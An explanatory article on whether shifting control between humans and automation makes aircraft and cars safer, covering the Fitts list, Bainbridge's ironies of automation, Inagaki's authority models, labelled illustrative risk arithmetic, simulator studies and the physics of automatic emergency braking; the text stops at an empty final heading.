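# Does shifting control between humans and machines make vehicles and aircraft safest?

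## The claim and where it came from

Under dynamic allocation of control, control moves between a human and a machine, or they change how they share it, while a vehicle or aircraft is operating. An airline crew flies the takeoff by hand, uses the autopilot for the cruise, and may take back control for the landing. A driver on a motorway lets the car keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, then brakes for the exit. Many new cars also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts an imminent collision, whether or not the driver has noticed anything. Engineers and psychologists have worked on such arrangements since the 1970s, first in aviation and later in cars. Some of these researchers claim that shifting control is safer than leaving it with the human, leaving it with the machine, or dividing it in any way that designers fix in advance.

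The argument is that machines react faster and control more steadily than people, while people cope better with situations nobody planned for. If each takes over at the moments that suit it, the pair should do better than either alone. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper on airline cockpits, Wiener and Curry (1980) described something close to this as the "almost mandatory" opening of papers in their field. Such openings said that automatic devices are extremely good at moment-to-moment control but need a flexible human behind them in case of breakdowns and surprises. Wiener and Curry accepted this, but they also accepted a second common view that is in tension with it, which is that the same flexible human is not very good at monitoring and is quite likely to miss the signal that flexibility is needed.

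The conclusion depends on more than the two premises. There has to be an arbiter (the person, rule or program that decides when control moves and to whom), and it has to recognise in time which kind of moment this is. Whoever receives control has to be ready for it. The transfer also must not produce mistakes that neither party would have made alone. Wiener and Curry describe an accident in which it did. A Swift Aire Lines Nord 262 had just left Los Angeles when a safety device feathered the right propeller, which means turning its blades edge-on to the air. The device does this when it senses that an engine has lost power, so that a hurried crew cannot shut down the wrong one. The right engine was healthy, but a broken hydraulic hose had made the sensor give a false reading. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and the flight ended in a fatal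 ditching in the Pacific. A fast machine and an adaptable crew had together made the error that the device was there to prevent, although one accident doesn't show how often this happens.

### From a fixed list to "who does what, and when"

Both premises go back to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of a future air navigation and traffic control system. It contained a list of what people do better and what machines do better, which later writers nicknamed MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, a long account of how the field got from that list to dynamic allocation, reproduces its eleven entries. In slightly shortened form they are:

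| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning and computation |
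| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than their reputation suggests. They compared people only with the machines of their day and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. They also urged great caution about assuming, as many later designs do, that people could watch over a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down.

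Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer, judged the list well out of date. He wrote in *Automation as alien* that sensors and computers now clearly exceed people on many of the abilities that Fitts had credited to people. The second premise therefore needs rechecking with each generation of machines. Researchers are still testing the list. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on how a person and a robot should divide a physical task that involves both position and force.

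Other critics, including Nehemiah Jordan in 1963, thought it was a mistake to compare people with machines at all. Jordan argued that once engineers can describe what a person does in terms that suit a machine, they can build a machine to do it better and leave the person out of the design. He accepted the facts in the list but wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary instead of scoring them against each other. Inagaki also repeats Sheridan's practical complaint that designers can't use the list without knowing how well people and machines each perform in the particular setting, and mostly nobody has those data. The other traditional methods were no better for the operator. Designers could automate everything they knew how to automate and leave people the rest, or they could choose whichever was cheaper.

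All these methods fix the split between human and machine during design, but circumstances change afterwards. A person who outperforms the machine at the start of a shift may not do so after hours of work, or when there are only seconds to act. Inagaki's example is an airliner's navigation, which has a lateral part (where the aircraft goes over the ground) and a vertical part (how it climbs and descends). Pilots usually handle both during takeoff. In the climb they may keep the lateral part and give the vertical part to the automation, in the cruise they often give up both, and during the descent they may take one back. A permanent split would have to automate neither part, only the lateral, only the vertical, or both. None of these options is practical, so designers have to decide when each task changes hands as well as who does it.

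The researchers who built a programme on this idea reached it while working on a US Air Force project, begun in 1974 at the University of Illinois, to put artificial intelligence in the cockpit. At first they cared about making the technology work, not about how pilots would get on with it. Then they found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Fitts's list did not help, and William Rouse later recalled that the frustration led them to ask why a task should belong strictly to one performer when often either could do it acceptably. He named the result adaptive aiding, and his 1988 paper on it became a standard reference. Most writers now say adaptive automation, meaning automation whose share of the work changes with the situation or with the operator's workload or state.

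Moving control between human and machine does not by itself make an arrangement adaptive, as another of Inagaki's examples shows. A crew has programmed an automatic landing on one runway when the controller reports a strong wind and sends them to the opposite end, which has no equipment for automatic landings and an approach that crosses mountains. The pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, under time pressure. Control has moved from machine to human, but at a bad moment and for no reason to do with safety or workload. The safety claim therefore needs a rule for when control should move. That rule can rest on a particular event, a measurement of the operator, or a model that predicts how busy the operator is about to be.

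### Trading, sharing, and who starts the transfer

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working at MIT on remotely operated undersea vehicles, distinguished between trading and sharing control, and the field still uses the distinction. A human and a machine trade control when they take turns being fully in charge of the same task, and share control when they both act on it at the same time. A driver who lets the car steer itself along a motorway and takes the wheel back at the exit is trading control. A driver who keeps steering while the car reads the lane markings and adds a little torque to the wheel is sharing it.

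Whether control is shared or traded can depend on what one counts as the task. If the driver steers while the car manages the speed, Inagaki classes this as sharing, because the two have divided the job of driving. Speed control taken by itself looks like trading, since the driver has handed it over and will later take it back. The distinction still matters to engineers, because trading needs a machine that can do the whole task alone, while sharing needs a way to combine two sets of forces and to settle authority, meaning whose command prevails when human and machine disagree.

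Car makers and regulators instead use the levels of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE International, three of which matter here. In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch throughout and remains responsible. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives within set limits and the driver may look away, but must resume control within a given time when the car signals a takeover request. In driverless operation (Level 4), the vehicle drives within set limits and brings itself to safety without needing a human driver. AEB is not on this scale because it acts only for a moment and does not drive the car.

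Either the human or the machine can start a transfer of control. A driver starts one by pressing a button to switch on cruise control. In a machine-initiated transfer, the machine takes or gives up control without a human command. Rouse argued for allowing this because people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for arranging it, and anyone with enough capacity left to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the job without one.

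The early laboratory results that Inagaki collects are mixed on whether the person or the computer should decide when to automate a task. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found in 1991 that people doing several tasks managed one of them more efficiently when they chose for themselves whether to automate another. Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that leaving the choice to people might be less beneficial than leaving it to the computer when the workload could jump without warning. A year earlier, the same group had noticed that tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to. None of these people were driving or flying, so the results apply only loosely to vehicles and aircraft. But they suggest that leaving the choice to people works worst when they are surprised or tired, which are the conditions safety systems are meant to handle.

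Sheridan and Verplank's ten-point scale of levels of automation, which is unrelated to the SAE levels, includes several steps between the human deciding and the machine deciding. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards. *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) applies the scale to a car whose cruise control detects that the vehicle in front is braking too hard for its own ordinary braking to cope. At level 4 the system would only sound an alert. At level 6 it would also brake if the driver had not responded within two seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres. At level 7 it would brake first and explain later, which could leave the driver unaware of what was happening.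 The system could also alert and brake at the same time. Inagaki had earlier helped to add level 6.5 to the scale for this option, which avoids the delay and still tells the driver what is happening.

### What automation leaves to the person

A human who receives control may not be ready to use it. Part of the problem is a lack of situation awareness, which means seeing what is around, understanding it, and anticipating what happens next. A driver with good situation awareness sees the turned front wheel of a parked car, realises that the car may pull out, and gets ready to brake. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of the machine but is made while the machine is in another. Inagaki's example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, whose crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees while the computer, in a different mode, was flying a descent of 3,300 feet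 per minute. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and readiness that comes from watching a machine instead of acting.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how good engineering produces this problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and is also supposed to step in when the automation fails. These interventions are rare and hard, and the operator gets almost no practice at them.

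She then works through what an intervention requires. The operator needs manual skill, which fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Intervening also requires noticing that something is wrong, yet even highly motivated people cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Because conditions are abnormal when operators take over, they need more skill than usual, but automation has left them with less. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on training.

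Airlines were already seeing something like this. Wiener and Curry quote a flight training manager on conscientious first officers who returned to the older Boeing 707 for their first command training after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. The manager noticed a certain inactivity or complacency in them, and the airline doubled their en-route training time. The evidence here is one manager's impression rather than measured performance.

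Inagaki and colleagues measured reaction times in their car experiment, though only for twenty students in a simulator. The students followed another vehicle with the cruise control on and had to brake whenever it slowed sharply. Before they had any alerts, they took 1.62 seconds on average to react. After a run of correct alerts, this fell to 1.29 seconds. When the system then missed one, the average rose to 2.63 seconds, about a second slower than with no alert system. Half the students met a second missed alert straight afterwards and reacted to it in 1.73 seconds, so the first miss had made them more alert. It is not clear that this lasted, since their ratings of trust in the alerts soon recovered. The experimenters concluded that a car needs some technical backup for a driver who has come to rely on it.

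Bainbridge's conclusion also narrows the second premise. She wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, but are less effective when they are. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Many emergencies on the road and some in the air unfold this quickly.

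*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which takes up Bainbridge's argument four decades later, defends the human side. It criticises the habit of treating variability in human performance as a liability to eliminate, and argues that few of the profession's usual remedies would work without that variability. This may well be right, but it is hard to measure, because when an adaptable human rescues a bad situation there is often no accident and so no accident report, whereas many reports record human failures.

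### Who should have the last word

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to build. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) of NASA argued that the pilot should stay in charge. He acknowledged that automation had helped, since crashes in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground had dropped sharply since airliners began to carry ground proximity warnings in 1975. But he also saw a new class of accident, which the interaction between the automation and the crew had caused or helped to cause. In two airline accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews had apparently not checked the aircraft's configuration before takeoff, and the automatic device meant to catch that omission gave no warning. He proposed human-centered automation, whose central principle is that the human keeps final authority, so only the human may decide whether and when a task passes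 between human and machine. The ground proximity warning fits this principle because it alerts the pilots and leaves the manoeuvre to them.

Inagaki thinks the principle is reasonable but denies that it always holds. When an engine fails during the takeoff run, the pilots have a second or two to recognise the alert, understand it, decide whether to stop, and begin stopping. In his probability model of that decision, authority belongs with the human at low speed and, in some circumstances, with the computer near the speed at which stopping is no longer safe. He concedes that computers also fail. If a computer decides when control moves, people may have to monitor it on top of their other work.

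Other proposals give the human more to do. A US National Research Council committee considering air traffic control recommended heavy automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to keep making most decisions. The University of Illinois project *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* reversed the usual cockpit roles, so that the pilot flies while the automation monitors and steps in when needed. This answers Bainbridge fairly directly, because automation does not get bored of monitoring. In cars, David Abbink of Delft University of Technology would have driver and machine steer together through forces on the same wheel for as long as the driver remains responsible. Joost de Winter, who has debated him on the point, would delegate driving to automation wherever feasible.

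De Winter's position has an older source in Sheridan's *Human centered automation* (1995). Sheridan described the human's usual role as monitor, supervisor and backup all at once, and he doubted that people are suited to those roles. Human input can be slow and unreliable, and keeping a person in the loop is not automatically a good idea. He pointed to high-speed trains and nuclear power plants, where designers already keep operators off the controls in critical situations.

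## Why switching could beat either controller alone

Engineers who disagree about whether the human or the machine should have final authority mostly accept that switching control well between them could be safer than relying on either alone. Under ideal conditions, this follows from simple arithmetic. Real conditions add risks, and switching is safer only if those risks stay small.

Let s stand for a situation, for instance "the car ahead brakes hard on a wet road". Let h(s) be the probability that a human controller crashes in that situation, and m(s) the probability that the machine does. If the human always has control, the overall risk is the average of h(s) over all situations, with common situations counting for more than rare ones. If the machine always has control, it is the average of m(s) over the same situations. A perfect arbiter gives each situation to whichever controller has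 the lower risk, so the risk there is min(h(s), m(s)), the smaller of the two numbers. The smaller of two numbers is never greater than either of them. Since this holds in every situation, it also holds for the averages:

average of min(h, m) ≤ average of h, and average of min(h, m) ≤ average of m

So perfect switching is never riskier than the better single controller. How much safer it is depends on the situations where the controller that is riskier overall is the safer one. Compared with a machine that always has control, perfect switching lowers risk by m(s) − h(s), but only in situations where the human is safer. If the machine is at least as safe as the human in every situation, switching gains nothing. The claim that people cope better with the unplanned therefore supports switching only if it holds for situations that actually occur and are common or dangerous enough to matter.

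Some invented figures illustrate how much switching could help. Suppose that 90% of emergencies are routine and 10% are novel. In routine emergencies, a human crashes 10 times in 1,000 and a machine twice. In novel ones, the human crashes 20 times in 1,000 and the machine 60 times. Over 1,000 emergencies, the human alone would have 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 crashes, and the machine alone would have 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8. A perfect arbiter would assign routine emergencies to the machine and novel ones to the human, resulting in 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 crashes, about half as many as the machine alone and a third as many as the human alone.

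### What imperfect switching costs

The risk of 20 in 1,000 was for a human who had been driving all along. Someone who has been idle and takes over in the middle of an emergency starts with the handicaps that Bainbridge described. Experiments on takeovers can measure how much these handicaps add to the risk, but for this example, suppose they raise the human's risk in novel cases from 20 to 50. Even if the arbiter never makes a mistake, the total is now 6.8, and switching has lost three quarters of its advantage over the machine alone.

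The arbiter will also make mistakes. If it fails to recognise 30% of the novel cases and leaves them with the machine, the total rises slightly, to 7.1. If it also hands over 10% of the routine cases by mistake, and the startled human crashes in 25 of every 1,000 of these, the total rises to about 9.2, which is better than the human alone but worse than the machine alone.

| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Crashes per 1,000 emergencies |
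|---|---|
| Human alone | 11.0 |
| Machine alone | 7.8 |
| Perfect switching | 3.8 |
| Faultless arbiter, but transfer raises the human's risk in novel cases to 50 | 6.8 |
| As above, and the arbiter misses 30% of novel cases | 7.1 |
| As above, and the arbiter wrongly hands over 10% of routine cases at a risk of 25 | 9.2 |

The missed cases do little harm here, because a human who has just taken over is only slightly better than the machine. The false handovers do a lot, because routine emergencies are nine times as common and each mistake replaces a risk of 2 with a risk of 25. In general, switching beats the machine alone only if

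(share of novel cases) × (fraction recognised) × (machine's risk − human's risk after transfer)

is greater than

(share of routine cases) × (fraction handed over by mistake) × (human's risk after transfer − machine's risk).

With the figures above, the gain is 0.1 × 0.7 × 10 = 0.7 crashes per 1,000 emergencies, and the loss is 20.7 times the fraction of routine cases that the arbiter hands over by mistake. The two balance when that fraction is about 3.4%. If only 1% of emergencies were novel, they would balance at about 0.3%. So as engineers turn more novel emergencies into routine ones, the arbiter has to be more accurate for handing over to a human to be worthwhile.

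Measured error rates for an arbiter are hard to find, but Makoto Itoh of the University of Tsukuba has reported some for a system that tries to detect distracted drivers. *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes simulator runs in which drivers did mental arithmetic for two minutes while a program measured how long their eyes rested on each point. For the four drivers reported, the program recognised the distraction in 59% to 88% of cases and raised a false alarm in 5% to 17%. A method that used blood flow at the ear lobe took up to half a minute to detect distraction in half of the trials. These are early results from a few people, and inferring what someone is thinking about is harder than noticing a stationary lorry, but the results suggest that the error rates in the example are plausible.

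In principle, a designer who knew all these numbers would never do worse than the better single controller, because they could disable handovers whenever those did more harm than good. But nobody knows these numbers for situations that are rare by definition. Sheridan made the same complaint about the Fitts list.

Another difficulty is that h(s) changes with what the arrangement had the human doing beforehand, and even with how often control switches. In 1995, Scallen, Hancock and Duley ran a laboratory study, which Inagaki summarises, that switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They found that very short cycles disrupted performance.

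Systems that step in only in emergencies may avoid most over-reliance. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, argued that drivers have little reason to rely on automatic emergency braking because they rarely see it work and it acts too briefly for them to use the attention it frees. Cruise control is different, because a driver who relies on it can relax at once. He offers no measurements to support this argument from incentives. He also reports that Japanese regulators at the time still worried about over-reliance, and that this was why such systems were sold as a way to soften collisions rather than avoid them.

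Some situations are dangerous whichever controller is in charge. If a load falls off a lorry a few metres ahead, h(s) and m(s) are both high, so the smaller of the two is high as well. Only a lower speed or a longer gap would have helped. Handing control to the human at the last moment doesn't prevent the collision, though it does mean that the human is in control when it happens.

### Warning the driver or acting for the driver

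The arbiter can often watch the driver instead of having to predict, as in the example, which controller will do better. A car braking ahead poses little risk if the driver already has a foot on the brake, but a large risk if the driver is reading a message. If s includes what the driver is doing, the arbiter can leave the situation to the driver and bring in the machine only when the driver is visibly failing to handle it.

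Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked out when such a machine should take control and when it should only warn. They considered drivers who are late with a necessary action, such as braking, and drivers who begin a wrong one, such as moving into an occupied lane.

In the late-action case, the computer first checks the traffic. If it classifies the situation as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it intervenes only if it detects no braking. Either check can go wrong. Let D be the probability that the computer recognises a real danger, N the probability that it correctly detects that the driver is doing nothing, and R the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two checks fail independently of each other, so the probabilities multiply. If the danger is real and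 the driver is doing nothing, then

- a warning prevents the accident with probability D × N × R
- automatic braking prevents it with probability D × N

R cannot be greater than 1, so braking prevents at least as many of these accidents as warning, and more if any driver ignores the warning or reacts too late. Poor sensors do not change the ranking, because they reduce both results by the same factor. With D at 0.95, N at 0.99 and R at 0.8 (invented values again), a warning prevents 75% of the accidents and braking prevents 94%.

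Part of this result comes from the formulas' assumption that automatic braking prevents the accident whenever the computer applies it. A real car may be too close to stop, or the road too slippery. A warned driver would usually have even less room to stop, because reacting takes a second or more, but might steer around the obstacle, which a system that only brakes can't do.

The computer can also intervene when it should not. It might fail to detect that the driver is already braking, although this should be rare, since a modern car senses its own brake pedal directly. The driver would then hear a pointless warning or feel the car brake a little harder than expected. The more serious error is to classify a safe road as dangerous. If F is the probability of that error, a driver who is rightly doing nothing gets a false intervention with probability F × N, whether the system warns or brakes.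 A false warning is a nuisance, but sudden braking on a clear road may cause a rear-end collision.

Designers can reduce F by having the computer collect more data before it warns or acts. This suits braking much better than warning, because a warning has to leave the driver time to react. A system that acts can wait until it is nearly certain, which is perhaps a better argument for letting the computer act than the formulas are. The argument is stronger for cars than for aircraft. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, notes that a cockpit warning of high ground ahead comes 20 to 30 seconds before the predicted impact, while a collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before.

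An example of the wrong-action case is a driver who is about to change lanes without having noticed a faster vehicle coming up from behind in the other lane. Here the computer makes its checks in the opposite order, first looking for signs that the driver is about to move and then checking whether the lane is clear. One sign is frequent glances at the side mirror. *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) describes a method that counts a truck driver's glances over the previous ten seconds and can detect the intention a couple of seconds before the truck begins to change lanes.

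The computer can then warn the driver or resist the steering. Soft protection stiffens the wheel, but the driver can still turn it. Hard protection blocks or cancels the driver's steering for a while, and the driver can't override it. In the comparison below, I is the probability that the computer detects the intended move, and D is the probability that it recognises the danger.

| Response | Probability of preventing the accident | What happens if the lane was really clear |
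|---|---|---|
| Warning | I × D × (chance that the driver breaks off after a warning) | The driver hears a false alarm and can ignore it |
| Soft protection | I × D × (chance that the driver breaks off when the wheel stiffens) | The driver must push harder to change lanes |
| Hard protection | I × D | The driver cannot change lanes |

Hard protection prevents the most accidents because, like automatic braking, it doesn't depend on the driver's reaction. The formulas don't rank soft protection against a warning. If the driver tries to move into a clear lane, a false intervention is equally likely under all three. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that engineers can easily make false interventions rare, since engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and no single threshold will suit drivers who differ in skill and sense of risk.

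If the computer wrongly infers that a driver wants to change lanes, protection, which makes the steering wheel resist, can have an advantage over a warning. The driver hears the needless warning but may never notice the protection, because the wheel resists only when the driver steers. This advantage depends on the system switching on silently, but silence makes the resistance more likely to confuse a driver who does feel it.

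Hard protection can block the driver's least bad option. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* (roughly, "Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), gives the example of a full petrol tanker that brakes suddenly so close ahead that even full braking will not avoid a collision. Moving into the next lane might then be the least bad option, even with another car approaching, but a locked wheel would prevent it. Soft protection would let the driver change lanes, but it also lets a mistaken driver override a correct intervention.

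### When real danger is rare

Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas all give either the chance of preventing an accident when there is danger or the chance of a false intervention when there is none. They don't include how often danger arises, and on the road safe moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car closes in on the vehicle ahead a million times, and that 100 of these approaches will end in a crash unless something makes the driver or the car brake. The system detects 99% of the real dangers and wrongly detects danger in 0.1% of the safe cases. It will intervene correctly 99 times and falsely about 1,000 times. Even with these low error rates, about ten out of every eleven interventions are false.

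If the system only warns, drivers who hear ten false alarms for each real one may stop responding, so R falls. If it brakes, each false braking may cause a rear-end collision. If 80% of drivers respond to a warning, braking prevents about 20 more crashes per million occasions than warning does. But the 1,000 false brakings outweigh this advantage if more than about 2% of them cause a crash of equal severity. So acting always prevents more of the accidents it targets than warning does, but it doesn't always reduce the total.

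The total is much more sensitive to F than to D. If engineers cut the rate of false danger from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, there are only 10 false brakings per million occasions, and braking is safer than warning even if every false braking ends in a crash. We can learn which of these cases describes real cars only from crash records.

### How drivers responded

Simulator experiments at Tsukuba tested both the collision predictions and whether drivers would put up with the interventions. For Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, ten students drove at about 80 km/h on a two-lane road with occasional lane closures. They also answered a spoken sum every three seconds, which was meant to dull their awareness of the traffic. In one scenario the driver had to leave a closed lane while a faster car sat in the blind spot. In another, a car from the closed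 neighbouring lane cut in and braked. The students drove with no help, with a spoken warning, and with a system that acted by itself, and they had these numbers of collisions:

| Scenario | No help | Warning | Machine acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves towards a car in the blind spot (machine cancels the steering) | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Another car cuts in and brakes (machine brakes) | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

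Both kinds of help worked, but practice may explain some of the improvement because everyone drove without help first. The braking results fit the formulas. The steering results don't, because hard protection should have prevented at least as many collisions as the warning. However, the difference between one collision and three is too small to mean much. The students thought cancelling their steering was as effective as warning them, but less acceptable. They reported no such difference for braking.

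Inagaki and Sheridan saw the same pattern in related experiments. They conjectured that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) suggests a somewhat different cause. Its participants accepted a system that intervened without being asked, as long as it could not surprise them. Similarly, in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006), the drivers who did not appreciate the interventions were those who could not tell what the system was trying to do, even though it had greatly reduced accidents.

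A later experiment supports the idea that surprise matters more than the loss of authority. In *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, Itoh and Inagaki (2012) compared a warning, soft protection and hard protection for preventing collisions with a vehicle in the blind spot. Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection, as the formulas predict, and this time drivers found it as acceptable as the other two. In the earlier *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) found that soft protection helped but, as expected, was less effective when drivers who were unsure what was happening drew the wrong conclusion.

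If hard and soft protection fail in different circumstances, a designer might switch between them. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) reports a study in which 42 people used such a system in a simulator over a month. The system stiffened the wheel when the driver could see part of the other car, and took over the steering when that car was entirely in the blind spot. Collisions fell significantly as soon as people had the system, and their driving, trust and understanding improved further with practice and training. The need for training is a concern, because drivers in earlier work by the same group had misunderstood how strongly the system was intervening, and many collisions followed when they and the automation steered against each other. Neither controller would have had these crashes alone, and Inagaki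 and Sheridan's formulas don't account for them.

Inagaki's 2005 paper describes simulations of the cruise control that detects hard braking ahead, in which the simulated driver becomes less attentive the longer the automation works well. Accidents were significantly more common when the system only sounded an alert than when it also braked, either immediately or after the driver failed to respond. The result depends on the driver model, but it shows how relying on warnings can fail even when every warning is correct.

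### An engine failure during take-off

The best-developed analysis of who should decide comes from aviation. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the crew must either stop on the runway or take off and return for an emergency landing. The crew works out a speed called V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway length and other conditions. The standard rule is to stop below V1 and continue from V1 onwards, because by then there isn't enough runway left to stop.

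Inagaki's 2000 probability model divides authority over this decision between pilot and computer. The sensor that reports the failure can give a false alert. The pilot may judge the alert correctly, judge it wrongly, or hesitate, which is realistic because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure. A pilot who hesitates follows one of two policies, trusting the alert or treating the engine as sound. After a mistake, the aircraft may take off when it should have stopped, stop for no reason, or try to stop too late and run off the end of the runway, and the model assigns these outcomes different losses.

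He then compared the expected loss for a pilot and for an automated system, depending on how close the aircraft was to V1 when the alert came.

| When the alert comes | Who can begin to stop by V1 | Lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and computer | Pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | Computer, and a pilot who does not hesitate | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1 | Computer only | Depends on the circumstances |
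| So close to V1 that there is no time left | Neither | Computer |

Human judgment is worth having at low speed, even if it is sometimes slow or wrong, probably because the pilot has time to recognise some false alerts. More surprisingly, the computer does better in the last row even though it also reacts too slowly to stop the aircraft in time, so reaction speed can't be the reason. When it is too late to stop, the right response is to continue, but a hesitant pilot who trusts the alert may try to stop anyway.

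The alert contributes to this mistake. Cockpits of the time displayed "engine failure", which means "stop" below V1 and "continue" above it, so pilots had to work out which applied before they could act. Inagaki showed that if the display said "go" or "abort" instead, the pilot's expected loss in the last row would equal the computer's. In the model, a better display can therefore reduce expected loss as much as transferring authority to the computer.

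Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested direct instructions and computer takeover in a twin-engine aircraft simulator in 1999. The instructions helped people decide correctly, but some still ran off the runway when they had full authority. Nobody did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off once it calculated that a human could not begin to stop before V1. Specifying when control should move was unusually easy in this experiment because it involved only one kind of failure and a known speed limit.

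## Cars that brake or steer by themselves in an emergency

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is probably the most common machine-initiated transfer of control on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that twenty carmakers have met a voluntary commitment to fit AEB to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) that they sell in the United States. With so many of these cars in use, researchers can check in crash records whether a car that acts is safer than one that only warns, as the formulas and most of the simulator results suggest.

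### How the car decides to brake

AEB relies on a forward-facing camera, a radar, or both. The radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing, and software identifies the object from the camera's picture. The software must also determine whether the object is in the car's path. This is harder on a bend, where a guardrail can be straight ahead of a car that is about to turn away from it.

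The software then calculates the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) is 1.8 seconds from hitting a stationary car 25 metres ahead. If the vehicle ahead is moving but braking, the software has to allow for that, because the gap will shrink faster than it would at the current speeds.

When the time to collision gets short, the car warns the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration. It adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently, and brakes by itself if the driver does nothing. In most designs the driver can cancel the braking by steering away or pressing the accelerator hard, so the driver keeps control in principle but has only about a second to use it.

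Designers make the car wait before it brakes, since many drivers who seem to be heading for a collision are about to brake or change lanes anyway. How long it can wait follows from the physics. A car that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to lose a closing speed v. At speed v it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so to avoid the collision it has to start braking when the time to collision is still

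v/2a + the system's own delay

On a dry road, a car's braking deceleration, a, is about 8 metres per second squared. If the system needs 0.3 seconds to decide and build up brake pressure, then at 50 km/h it has to start responding at least 1.2 seconds before the car would hit a stationary vehicle, when that vehicle is 16 metres away. At 145 km/h (90 mph), it has to start at least 2.8 seconds before, at 113 metres.

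A driver who intends to steer around the obstacle can wait longer before acting than one who intends to brake. Moving two metres sideways takes about 0.9 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, whatever the forward speed. At 50 km/h, the last moments to brake and to swerve are close together, so when the car brakes, the driver has little time left to swerve. At 145 km/h, the car has to brake almost two seconds before the driver would need to swerve. A system that prevents high-speed crashes will therefore sometimes brake for drivers who would have avoided the obstacle themselves.

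People take much longer than 0.3 seconds to brake. The table applies the students' average delays in Inagaki and colleagues' simulator experiment to the car travelling at 50 km/h with a stationary vehicle 25 metres ahead. It assumes equally hard braking in every case.

| Who brakes | Delay | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver without alerts | 1.62 s | 22.5 m | 34.6 m | Hits at 45 km/h |
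| Driver with a correct alert | 1.29 s | 17.9 m | 30.0 m | Hits at 32 km/h |
| Driver waiting for an alert that fails | 2.63 s | 36.5 m | 48.6 m | Hits at 50 km/h |
| AEB (assumed delay) | 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 16.2 m | Stops 9 m short |

The average driver without alerts travels most of the 25 metres before touching the brake. Other drivers may well be faster than those students, but even one who reacted in one second would hit the vehicle at 14 km/h. A real AEB system would probably only be warning the driver at 25 metres. Its short delay would let it wait until about 16 metres to brake and still stop just short of the vehicle.

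### What happened to rear-end crashes

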